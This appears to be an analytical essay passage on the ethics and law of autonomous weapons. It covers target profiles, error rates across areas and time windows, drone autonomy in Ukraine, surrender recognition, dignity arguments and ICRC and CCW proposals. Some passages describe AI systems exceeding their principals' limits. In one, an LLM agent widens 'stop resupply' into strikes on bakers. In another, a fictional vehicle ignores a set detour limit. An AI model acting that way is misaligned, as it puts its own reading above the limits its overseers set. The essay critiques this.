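Armies could solve this problem by forbidding weapons to learn after activation, but a fixed system may still fail in conditions its developers left out. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose makers say they used more than 800,000 frames to train its software. At normal film speeds, that is less than ten hours of footage, and Wood and colleagues doubt that it is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. The comparison is a little unfair, because successive frames of a film are nearly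 identical, while the developers may have chosen 800,000 very different pictures. A commander needs to know whether those pictures included, for example, a tank under netting, half hidden by a barn, in fog, and she can't learn that from the total number of frames.

Complex software does not always leave the user more uncertain. A complicated classifier that responds to only one type of tank might leave her much less uncertain than a mine's simple pressure plate would.

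### Surroundings that change

According to the ICRC, a weapon's unpredictability can come from its design, its environment or their interaction. The same software may therefore be predictable in the deep sea but unpredictable in a town. A town is an unstructured environment, meaning that it contains many kinds of people and objects whose status and behaviour change unpredictably.

In the province, the drones will find tanks in situations that nobody listed beforehand. A farmer may be towing one away with his tractor, as Ukrainian farmers did with abandoned Russian tanks in 2022. A family may be resting in the shade of another. Both tanks fit the target profile. A better camera would show the tow rope and the family more clearly, but the drones would hold their fire only if someone had given the software a rule or training examples for such cases.

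The enemy also deliberately makes the surroundings less predictable. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) names an intelligent adversary as one of the main differences between military and civilian robotics. Unlike fog, an enemy can adapt to a weapon's sensors. Once he discovers what attracts the drones, he can put heated plywood tanks in a village street as decoys. Engineers cannot test the software before the war against tricks that he invents during it.

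### How a larger area multiplies mistakes

A larger area gives a weapon more opportunities to make mistakes, but how much this matters depends on what is in the added area. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software recognises 90 per cent of tanks, mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, and attacks everything it identifies as a tank.

A small box in open country contains four tanks and ten civilian vehicles. On average, the drones will hit 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 tanks and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 civilian vehicles, so about 0.3 per cent of their attacks will be mistakes. The commander then extends the mission to a zone with 40 tanks and 4,000 civilian vehicles. The drones will now hit an average of 36 tanks and four civilian vehicles, so 10 per cent of their attacks will be mistakes.

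| Area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Share of mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small box | 4 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Ten such boxes | 40 | 100 | 36 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Open zone | 40 | 4,000 | 36 | 4 | 10% |

The middle row shows that size alone does not raise the share of attacks that are mistaken. Ten boxes like the first produce ten times as many mistaken attacks, but also ten times as many correct ones. The share is higher in the open zone because it has a hundred civilian vehicles for every tank, while the box has two or three. Large areas tend to have more civilian vehicles per tank because armies concentrate their tanks in a few places and civilians drive everywhere. To bring the share back to 0.3 per cent, engineers would have to reduce false matches from one in 1,000 to one in 40,000.

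The commander's staff could wait for ten vehicles to leave the box, but they cannot keep track of 4,000. The commander may know before launch that the drones will probably hit about four civilian vehicles, but know nothing about the people inside that would let her spare them.

### How a longer window outlasts the reason

According to the ICRC, a munition that circles for two days leaves its user much less certain of the circumstances of an attack than one that flies for ten minutes. Suppose the commander's reason for attacking lapses at a rate of 5 per cent an hour (again an invented number), perhaps because the enemy withdraws or the two sides agree on a local ceasefire. The probability that her reason still holds after *t* hours is then e^(−0.05*t*), which is about 99 per cent after ten minutes, 67 per cent after eight hours and 9 per cent after two days.

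Most strikes will come before the end of the two days. If the drones strike at a steady rate throughout, the reason will still hold for about 38 per cent of the strikes on average.

If we combine this with the area example, 90 per cent of the strikes over two days in the open zone hit tanks, and the commander's original reason still holds for 38 per cent of those. If the two kinds of failure are independent, only about a third of all strikes hit a tank that she still has her original reason to destroy. For ten minutes in the small box, the figure is about 99 per cent. A long operation can also have the same effect as a large area, because drones watching one busy crossroads for two days may encounter 4,000 civilian vehicles.

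The formula assumes a constant rate, but some reasons last longer than others. A general facing an armoured invasion may want to destroy every enemy tank until the invader gives up, whereas the valley commander's reason lapsed after twenty minutes. Before choosing an operating window, a user therefore has to ask how long her reason is likely to last.

Supervision can shorten the time between her judgement and the attack. If an officer checked every hour that the reason still held, and could recall the drones, the probability would never fall below 95 per cent. But a radio link alone would not be enough. According to the ICRC, an operator may have to follow continuously what the weapon is doing, exchange information with it and have enough time to change its course. That is hard to keep up for two days. Someone who has watched the drones find nothing for thirty hours may not be ready when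 they find something. The ICRC compares this to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot failed and the pilots had to take over without understanding their situation well enough.

### Searching drones in the war in Ukraine

Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let weapons search for targets by themselves, since a drone that loses its radio link must either abort its mission or continue without its operator. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert describes an operator who guides a drone to the target's area, where the drone finds and identifies the target itself. The human still chooses the area and has some reason to think there is a target in it. The expert also warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

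Ukraine says it relied partly on such autonomy in June 2025, when it smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries and attacked the aircraft there. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and activated their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Planners had chosen the bases and the route, and a bomber parked on a military airfield is hard to confuse with anything civilian. Much of the human link could therefore survive, even if nobody approved the activation of the warheads.

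The human link may have been weaker in a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station there crashed into a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and the remains of others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

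The claim comes from one side in the war. Examining a wreck can also reveal more about a drone's software than about its crew's orders, so it may not show what the crew had decided. If they had picked out that petrol station, the software merely completed their attack. If they had sent the drone to look for any petrol station, their intention was general. If they had sent it to find something worth hitting, they had hardly any intention that could explain the choice of target. The three people died because the drone hit a wall, so their deaths are not evidence that the software chose badly.

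Such weapons still seem to be rare. UNIAN reports that, according to an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), for example, describes a Ukrainian drone in which the AI takes control only for the last 500 metres.

### Accurate attacks that nobody considered

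Suppose the drones never mistake anything else for an enemy tank. On the second day, they destroy a tank battalion whose officers have been secretly arranging to change sides that night. In another valley, they destroy four tanks that were keeping looters away from a dam. Every target was an enemy tank, and the attacks may all have been lawful.

The commander would have spared both groups if she had known about them. She never decided that destroying them was worth it, because she hadn't thought of either case when she launched the drones. A drone can correctly recognize a target that fits her description even when she has no reason to attack it. She can think through most of the situations that might arise in a small area over ten minutes, but an operation across a province over two days could involve far more than she could imagine.

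The ICRC notes that few people would support autonomous nuclear weapons, even extremely predictable and reliable ones. Much of this reluctance comes from the scale of destruction, which makes even a tiny chance of error too high. But people would probably still object to a nuclear weapon that never missed its intended target. Whether to use it depends on what governments are saying to each other at that moment, which no target description can include.

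A general facing an invasion might reply that he wants every enemy tank destroyed, so his reason covers each strike. If he means it, a long search in open country may be traceable to him. But few generals would accept what follows, which is that the system may also destroy the enemy battalion that was about to defect to him. A reason broad enough to cover every possible strike in a province is often only that the targets are the enemy, and commanders regularly have better reasons to hold their fire.

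### When software interprets the order

In these examples, a person has written the target profile, but AI agents could take over that task too. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses other programs or devices to carry them out, and revises the plan as results come in.

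Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that combine battlefield data and manage operations, rather than weapons that fire by themselves. She admits it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. But she points to an American defence strategy of January 2026 that promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and to a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

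Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent decides for itself when it has enough information and when to consult a human.
2. It interprets its orders, divides them into smaller goals and changes their priority as the situation changes.
3. Its memory of earlier events affects how it interprets the next order, so it may respond differently to situations that look the same to an observer.
4. Human judgement counts only if it forms a key part of the explanation and justification of why one target was struck and not another.
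5. The analysis of battlefield data largely determines which target that is, so when an agent does the analysis, human judgement no longer plays a large enough part.

Suppose the commander types "stop the enemy from resupplying the town". The agent may work out that fuel lorries matter most, then the depot where the drivers sleep, then the bakery that feeds the garrison. Each step is an understandable reading of her order, but she never considered whether she was willing to kill bakers. If the agent also directs the drones, they use its interpretation as their target profile.

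Even if a human approves each strike, that person may contribute little to the outcome when an agent has selected the data they rely on. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that confirms the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's selection of evidence mainly explains them.

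The example shows only that a bad selection can make someone else's judgement worthless. Prosecutors and commanders have always depended on evidence that other people chose for them, and they can ask what is missing if they have the time. Davidovic's conclusion is more convincing when there is too much data for anyone to check, or when the agent directs the weapons itself and nobody examines its interpretation before people die.

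She thinks a ban on such agents would be unrealistic. Instead, she advises governments to stop relying on human judgement where it has become "window dressing", and to improve testing and oversight. This could save lives, but it would not satisfy someone who believes that every victim is owed a human reason, because better testing does not supply one. Her suggestion to put some safeguards beyond the language model's interpretation is more helpful here. A commander who fixed a list of permitted targets that the agent could not reinterpret would at least keep control of the target profile.

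### Orders to subordinates

Commanders also rely on people to interpret their orders. Under what Western armies call mission command, a commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets her subordinates work out how. Defenders of complex autonomy may ask why, if she can be responsible for an attack that a lieutenant planned without asking her, she cannot be responsible for one that a machine planned.

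Hepworth and colleagues propose extending mission command to machines by replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", in which a machine acts on its own within its commander's intent. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. They also think their model fits the way armies already assign responsibility.

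Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a route and tells the vehicle to consult her about any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When a fallen tree blocks the track, the only suitable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without consulting her, and she approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues regard the vehicle's decision as the kind of initiative people would expect from a human team.

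The story is persuasive partly because the vehicle's task is to save a life. Waiting for permission might have killed the casualty, so going beyond the limit was the safer choice. With a weapon, staying within the limit is usually safer. A drone that loses its link and turns back kills nobody, although troops who were counting on it may suffer. If it carried on because its software ranked the commander's general aim above her specific limits, it could kill people she had meant to spare.

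The story is also weak evidence that machines can understand orders well enough. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker gave a mixed verdict on whether machines can share an understanding of the mission, follow a commander's intent and use initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change this to a qualified yes after working through their example. But the fictional vehicle interprets its orders correctly because they wrote the story that way. They acknowledge elsewhere that people may not always be able to predict what such a machine will do, and that complex surroundings make misinterpretation more likely.

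Air forces are developing uncrewed "wingmen", such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, to fly under a human pilot's direction. Wood and colleagues expect that a pilot who commands more of these aircraft will have less attention for each, and that the pace of combat will tempt armed forces to treat her as a bottleneck. With a swarm, she may be unable to follow in real time how the aircraft coordinate. Under such conditions, she may formally be in command without knowing what her orders have led the aircraft to do.

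Hepworth and colleagues concede one difference between machines and human subordinates. Mission command depends on mutual trust, and a machine cannot trust its commander, even if she has confidence in it. A subordinate is also a moral agent, and this difference matters more to the question of who decides to kill. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to clear a village, and the lieutenant attacks one house but not the next. The captain may not know why, but the lieutenant does, because he saw someone firing from a window. He has turned her general intention into a specific one. If she sends a machine instead, nobody does this, and nobody considers the situations she did not consider herself.

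A lieutenant's moral agency does not make him reliable. He may misread his orders or attack the house out of revenge, and a machine might one day interpret orders more accurately than he does. But the lieutenant chooses whether to attack, and he can have good reasons for that choice and answer for it if he is wrong. So a captain can leave choices to him even when she cannot predict what he will do. A machine's unpredictability is harder to accept because the machine cannot supply reasons where the captain has given none.

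The philosopher Kate Devitt, who used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023, offers a better comparison than the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues explain that she modelled her proposal on the instructions patients write for their future medical care. A commander would set out in advance what a weapon may do in a range of situations, and the weapon could hold its fire in any situation the instructions did not cover, provided it could recognise one. The commander might be able to cover almost everything that could happen in a small box over ten minutes. But for a province over two days, either the drones would have to hold their fire much of the time, or the instructions would have to be so general that they again covered cases the commander had never considered.

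## Whether people may be targets, or only objects

In most of the cases so far, the target profile described an object, such as a tank, a radar or a missile. Experts call a weapon anti-materiel if its profile describes objects and anti-personnel if it describes people. These labels refer to what triggers an attack, so a munition that recognises only tanks is anti-materiel even though it kills their crews.

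The ICRC calls the type of target "perhaps the most important factor" in judging an autonomous weapon, ahead of the area, duration and surroundings of its use. It thinks the concerns about human agency, dignity and responsibility are most acute when a weapon targets people directly, and it has since called for a ban on such weapons. One possible reason the concerns are most acute there is that machines will make more mistakes about people than about objects. Another is that having a machine select people as targets degrades them, even if the machine makes no mistakes.

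A sentry gun can test both explanations. It is a machine gun on a fixed mount with its own sensors. Suppose one guards the edge of a military camp, and a soldier has set it to fire automatically for a month. Its profile follows a suggestion in Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, for how a machine might identify enemy troops: a heat signature the size of a human body, within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. One night, an enemy infantryman with a rifle comes out of the trees 300 metres away. (Some real sentry guns reportedly have an autonomous mode. As far as the ICRC knew in 2018, the ones that armies had deployed still needed a human to authorise each attack.)

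### When a target stops being a target

The infantryman is a lawful target when he leaves the trees. Then he notices the gun, lays his rifle at his feet and raises his hands. From that moment nobody may attack him, but he still matches the profile because he is a warm body less than half a metre from a rifle. The same would be true if he had tripped and knocked himself unconscious.

A profile of an enemy combatant would have to exclude everyone who is *hors de combat* while including civilians who have just joined the fighting. The ICRC finds it "highly doubtful" that anyone could program a weapon to make these distinctions, since what makes a person a combatant can change from one moment to the next.

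Engineers could add posture to the profile, so that the gun would not fire at someone who raised his hands. Sparrow argues that this would not be enough, because recognising surrender means recognising an intention. He thinks a soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, to signal this, and to make the signal so clear that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, so an observer has to work out from the context what a gesture means.

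The enemy may also fake a surrender to gain an advantage, which the law of war calls perfidy. If the gun held its fire whenever someone raised his hands, attackers could walk past it with their hands up and pick up their weapons on the other side. To prevent this, the gun would have to distinguish a fake surrender from a real one, which is harder than recognising raised hands. Sparrow doesn't think this is impossible in principle, but he expects it to remain very difficult for a long time.

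Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, takes the opposite view. He argues that the law of war depends mostly on visible behaviour, because soldiers could not follow rules that required them to read minds. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. According to Heller, recognising surrender therefore means classifying what is visible, and machines may eventually do it better than people. He accepts that other cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

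Heller was replying to *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025), which had criticised an earlier version of his claim. Schwarz and Renic point out that computer vision has particular trouble recognising human *actions*. People perform the same action in different ways, different actions can look alike, and bad weather or an awkward camera angle makes both problems worse. They also trace one of the figures behind Heller's optimism, an accuracy of nearly 95 per cent at detecting weapons, to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

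Heller is right that soldiers also have to rely on visible signs. But an action is harder to classify than an object because its meaning depends on what came before it. For half a second, a man raising his arm to surrender may look just like one about to throw a grenade, and an unconscious man gives no signal. Whether a machine can learn to handle such cases is an empirical question, so this argument would lose its force if machines made few enough mistakes.

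Sparrow offers three possible standards for how well a machine must recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers do when they make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He doesn't choose between them, but he says the strictest is arguable, because a soldier who has surrendered has a right to complete protection and there is no obvious upper limit on how well a machine could perceive.

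Recognising the signal is also only the first step in a surrender. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from a Geneva centre for security governance, divides surrender into an attempt, processing and completion. The sentry gun could respond to the attempt by holding its fire, but it could not search the infantryman or take him prisoner, so he might wait for hours if nobody else were nearby.

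The law forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors. Sparrow asks whether using a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender breaks this rule. Its user may sincerely wish the weapon were better at recognising surrender, but she should know that some of the people it kills may be trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks the answer depends on whether the rule only forbids armies to intend that nobody survives, or also requires them to protect the enemy's chance to surrender.

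The time between activation and attack matters here as well. A heavy torpedo may take up to forty minutes to reach a ship. If the ship surrenders in that time, and the person who fired had no sign that it was about to, Sparrow calls its destruction a tragedy but not a war crime. He is much less sure about a weapon that searches a wide area for weeks, because nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered. The sentry gun seems closer to the torpedo, since it never moves and its bullets arrive in under a second. But the soldier may have activated it three weeks before the infantryman left the trees, and knew nothing about the infantryman.

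### Does sorting people by sensor data degrade them?

Even if engineers solved these problems, and the gun never fired at anyone who had surrendered or was helpless, Renic and Schwarz (2023) would still object to it. Defenders of autonomous weapons often point to the atrocities that soldiers commit out of fear or hatred. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in modern history was cold and systematic, and that machines are more likely to accelerate such killing than to prevent it.

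They give several examples. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured or wounded. In Nazi concentration camps, a coloured triangle on each prisoner's uniform showed the category the SS had assigned them. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy bodies and saw anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. An intelligence source said that people hunted by the later American drone programme became just a "selector" to the analysts who followed them.

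Renic and Schwarz combine this history with the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. Their reasoning can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. An organisation that kills systematically first uses a few outward signs to put people into a fixed category, such as "enemy".
2. The category hides differences between these people, including differences that would show that some of them should not die.
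3. Those who carry out the killing defer to authority, settle into a routine and stop seeing their victims as human. Kelman called these processes authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation.
4. An autonomous weapon makes this way of killing part of the machinery. It can pick out a person only as a pattern in data, and it has no understanding that the pattern is a person.
5. Using such a weapon therefore degrades its targets, and it also weakens the moral agency of its users.

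Renic and Schwarz say they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. They describe systematic violence as ranging from the routine to the murderous, and point out that the rules of war also make conduct systematic.

Their examples are good evidence that broad categories and rewards for killing are dangerous. But people did the sorting in all of them, often while looking at their victims, so the examples cannot show how much worse a machine would make it. One of the dangers may even be smaller with a machine. American officers in Vietnam had reasons to report more bodies, whereas a sentry gun gains nothing by killing more people. (The officers who set its profile still might.)

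Sorting people by sensor data is not degrading in itself either. A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians also reduces them to shapes in a camera image, and nobody feels insulted. If the sentry gun degrades the infantryman, it must be because its user has let a match with the profile determine whether he dies.

Human soldiers also kill on the basis of outward signs, such as a uniform. Renic and Schwarz accept that armies have always classified their enemies, and think their objection is especially strong in cities and counterterrorism, where uniforms are little help. They also concede that soldiers constantly fail to look beyond the category, whereas a machine, they argue, lacks "the very capacity" to look beyond it. This seems right about the machine, but it makes their objection a version of the argument from moral agency. The lack of human judgement about the infantryman would degrade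 him, and the use of heat and radar data would add little to that.

Heller's 2025 reply addresses two claims that Schwarz and Renic repeated in their criticism of him, but not the historical comparison. The first claim is that machines with no conception of the value of life make war more violent. Heller complains that they never explain why. *Crimes of Dispassion* does explain it, arguing that routine and deference to computers remove the moments when somebody might object. That is a prediction about how armies will behave, and Heller is right to want evidence for it. The second claim is that this way of killing wrongs the victim whatever its results. Heller answers that it would be ethically problematic to reject weapons that caused fewer civilian deaths and less unnecessary suffering. This may be a good reason to use the gun, but it doesn't show that the infantryman isn't wronged.

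### The crew inside the tank

Suppose that a tank with a crew of four approaches the camp, and a munition that recognises tanks destroys it. All four die without anyone having made a decision about any of them. If selecting the infantryman by his heat and his rifle degrades him, it is hard to see why selecting these four by their armour would be more respectful. The munition may not detect the crew at all, whereas the sentry gun at least responds to a human body.

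In its 2018 report, the ICRC acknowledges that anti-materiel weapons can kill people inside vehicles, ships, aircraft and buildings, as well as people nearby. Its 2021 position paper quotes Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, who think the ethical concerns are greater when a weapon targets people but admit that one could also raise them about "inhabited military targets".

One answer is that the munition attacks the tank because it is a weapon, and the crew die because they are operating it. On Nagel's view, this would make the attack a response to something they are doing. But the infantryman is carrying a weapon too, so this answer also applies to him. It also wouldn't help for the commander to say that she is only destroying a machine and that the deaths are a side effect. The crew are lawful targets and she knows they are inside, so that description would treat them as if they weren't there.

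John Canning, an influential figure in the early American debate, wanted to apply the idea of function to people as well. He proposed that autonomous weapons attack the enemy's weapons rather than the enemy, and imagined machines that would destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubts this is practical, because almost anything powerful enough to disable a tank's cannon could also kill the crew, and an attack on a warship's guns could put a hole in the ship and endanger everyone on board.

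The answer from function does point to one important difference, which is whether people can give up the feature that makes them targets. A tank crew can climb out and get away from the tank, because the munition will not follow them. If the gun's profile requires a rifle, the infantryman can drop his and walk away. If the profile describes only a human shape inside a forbidden zone, he cannot give up the feature that makes him a target, because the weapon attacks him for being a person in a certain place.

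A different answer is that tanks have more stable profiles than people, because a tank usually remains a military objective as long as an army is using it. Sparrow thinks a machine might be able to recognise a tank crew's surrender, which typically involves turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank. A submarine can surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag while its crew come out on deck. Air-to-air combat has no widely agreed way to surrender, so an autonomous weapon could not fail to recognise an agreed signal there.

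These differences make mistakes less likely when the targets are objects, but they don't hold for every object and every person. The ICRC notes that objects also change status and that civilian and military ones can look alike. And some profiles of people are reliable, though only for a moment. Soldiers who are firing have not surrendered, so a sentry gun that only returned fire would be unlikely to kill anyone who was giving up. Sparrow argues that enemy troops would quickly learn to stop firing whenever such a weapon was near, which would make it much less useful. That would be a serious drawback for an attacking army, but the soldiers in the camp might be satisfied if the enemy stopped firing.

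The stability of the tank's profile does not answer the crew's complaint if that complaint is that nobody considered them. A stable profile gives the commander reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the four crew members were not killed by mistake.

The remaining answer is that targeting people and targeting objects differ only in degree. Suppose one munition homes in on a particular mobile phone, and another attacks any motorcycle on a certain track. Both are formally anti-materiel weapons, but the phone is in somebody's pocket, and the army wants to destroy the motorcycle because of who might be riding it. In these cases the object is little more than a sign that a person is there, so the ethical concerns are almost as great as if the target profile described the person. The concerns are much smaller when the object is an unattended radar.

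This answer fits the ICRC's own conclusion, which suggests that the ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether and might limit anti-materiel ones according to the danger to human life. That danger can't be measured only by the number of people at risk, because a warship with 200 sailors would then be a worse target than the infantryman. It also matters how reliably the object indicates that the people with it are liable to attack. The commander's reason for sinking an enemy warship applies to nearly everyone in its crew, including the cook, whereas the rider of a motorcycle could be an enemy courier or a midwife.

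This is the best of the three answers because it explains why attacking a tank seems less troubling than attacking a person, even though the tank has people inside. It also means that calling a weapon "anti-materiel" doesn't show that it is acceptable.

### From an incoming missile to an infantryman

Four targets illustrate how the objections from error and from dignity come apart.

| Target | Who dies if the weapon works | Objection from error | Objection from dignity |
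|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Normally nobody | Small if no friendly aircraft are near | None |
| Uncrewed drone | Normally nobody | Depends on telling it from a crewed aircraft | None |
| Crewed tank | The crew | Small in open country for a short time, large among civilians | Applies to the crew |
| Infantryman facing a sentry gun | The infantryman | Large with present technology | Applies to him |

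Whether a defence system may shoot down a missile without a human decision depends only on the risk of error. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that existing missile defences have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, so an operator is more likely to understand what might trigger them. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake would be a disaster, but nobody thinks it wrongs a missile to shoot it down without a human decision.

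Sparrow sees no moral requirement to spare a "surrendered" machine, such as an uncrewed drone, unless human lives are at stake. But it can be hard to know that nobody is on board, because some future tanks and aircraft may operate with or without a crew and look the same either way. If the software mistakes a crewed vehicle for an uncrewed one, people die in an attack that the user thought would kill no one.

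Whether the attack on the tank is acceptable depends partly on what dignity requires. Someone who believes that a human must decide about each victim has to reject the attack, however accurate the munition is. Others think it is enough for the commander to have a reason that covers everyone she kills, so they can accept the attack within tight limits. But they would also have to accept a sufficiently accurate attack on an infantryman. People who would let autonomous weapons attack crewed tanks but never infantrymen therefore can't rely on dignity alone. They also have to argue that machines make more mistakes about people than about tanks, or that being in a tank is better evidence that someone is liable to be attacked than merely having a human shape.

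With present technology, the risk of error is reason enough to reject the automatic sentry gun. If its software became almost perfect, the case against it would depend on dignity and on what would be lost by leaving the decision to a human. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the infantryman needs 200 seconds to reach the camp. A guard watching through the gun's camera has time to study him, shout a warning and decide whether to fire. ICRAC is an international group of experts who want to prohibit autonomous weapons. Its *Working Paper #2* (2018) proposed that automatic defences should wait for a human decision whenever a person can react in time, and should never attack people by themselves.

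When one man is walking towards the camp, waiting for the guard to decide does almost no harm, so even a weak claim of dignity is enough to require the wait. The claim would have to be much stronger to require waiting if a hundred armed men rushed the fence at once and the soldiers inside would die while the guard was deciding.

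## How proposed international rules draw the line

No treaty specifically forbids a soldier from leaving a sentry gun in automatic mode for a month. The general law of war limits how he may use it, but governments have never agreed on rules specific to autonomous weapons. Supporters of such rules have to turn a claim about what people owe their enemies into clauses that a military lawyer can apply to a particular weapon.

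### Humanity and public conscience

The law of war already refers to morality in the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, when governments could not agree on how to treat civilians who fought an occupying army. Under its modern wording, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause appears in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions and in the preamble to the CCW.

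Lawyers disagree about the clause's force. Some think it merely confirms that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. Others use it to interpret vague rules. In 2000, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia denied that humanity and public conscience were independent sources of law, but held that courts should consult them when a rule is not precise enough. Human Rights Watch gives the clause more force, arguing in a 2018 report that fully autonomous weapons would violate it because machines cannot show compassion or respect human dignity, and because so many people oppose the weapons.

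Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, had already rejected this kind of argument in 2013. He pointed out that the clause applies only where treaties leave a gap, and that many treaties already govern weapons. Those treaties specify whom the sentry gun may fire at, but not whether a human must make the decision to fire at a particular person. The clause doesn't settle whether this omission is a gap, as a critic can argue, or permission, as a defender can.

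It is also hard to establish what the public conscience dictates. Both sides could cite the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, in which people firmly rejected letting machines make life-and-death decisions but were less hostile to an autonomous defence system. The clause gives governments a reason to take moral objections seriously when they write new rules, but it is a weak basis for claiming they have already banned these weapons.

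### The ICRC's two bans

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked governments to adopt new binding rules that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Its legal position paper, dated October 2025, explains the proposal in more detail.

One ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this to include many systems that use machine learning and some swarms. In a complex swarm, the machines' interactions can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, so a commander could at best estimate how likely various outcomes are. The ICRC doubts that the commander could then limit the effects as the law requires.

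The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people. In 2021, the ICRC based it partly on ethical considerations "to safeguard humanity". The 2025 paper still calls such weapons ethically unacceptable, but it puts ethics and the Martens Clause outside its scope and argues mainly that machines cannot reliably recognise who is protected from attack. This argument may persuade governments that doubt the claims about dignity, but it also makes the ban easier to challenge if machines improve.

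For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes a combination of limits:

- The weapon may attack only objects that are military "by nature".
- The user must limit how long it operates, over what area and how many attacks it can make.
- She may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a human must supervise it and be able to switch it off in time. Otherwise it must have an effective mechanism that destroys or disables it.

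An object is military by nature if it is typical military equipment, such as a tank or a warship. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it carries civilians again. A tank seldom changes its status, but a user who activates a weapon against buses cannot know whether a bus will be carrying soldiers or civilians when the weapon detects it.

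Suppose a munition strikes five vehicles in an hour. Lawyers disagree about whether this is one attack or five, and about whether an attack begins when the user activates the weapon or when a vehicle triggers it. According to the ICRC, there are five attacks and all of them begin at activation, so it wants the user to judge every possible strike in advance. Similarly, a CCW protocol on mines already applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

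Even the ICRC accepts a general intention in place of a fresh human decision about each strike, though it tries to keep that intention narrow enough for the user to think through every strike it might lead to. The commander in the valley could meet this standard if she had good evidence that no refugees would use the road and, if feasible, kept the power to call off the munition. A commander who sent drones to search a province for two days could not meet it.

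Governments have written similar limits before. In 1907 they required some naval mines to become harmless after their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other things, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, but lasers used against equipment remain legal. The ICRC thinks such bans work best if adopted before armies have the weapon. That is plausible, but blinding lasers offered armies little they couldn't achieve by other means, while autonomous weapons could offer much more, especially against an enemy who jams radio links.

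### What the governments' experts agreed

The CCW's expert group agreed on its own text in September 2026, after three years of work. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the group's final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not binding, but its conclusions contain "elements" that governments might later put into an instrument. The word "instrument" is deliberately neutral and could mean a treaty or something weaker.

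The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised these elements a week later, according to an automatic transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies to them, and require control and human judgement to ensure they are used lawfully. They also require that people be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect, and include measures on responsibility.

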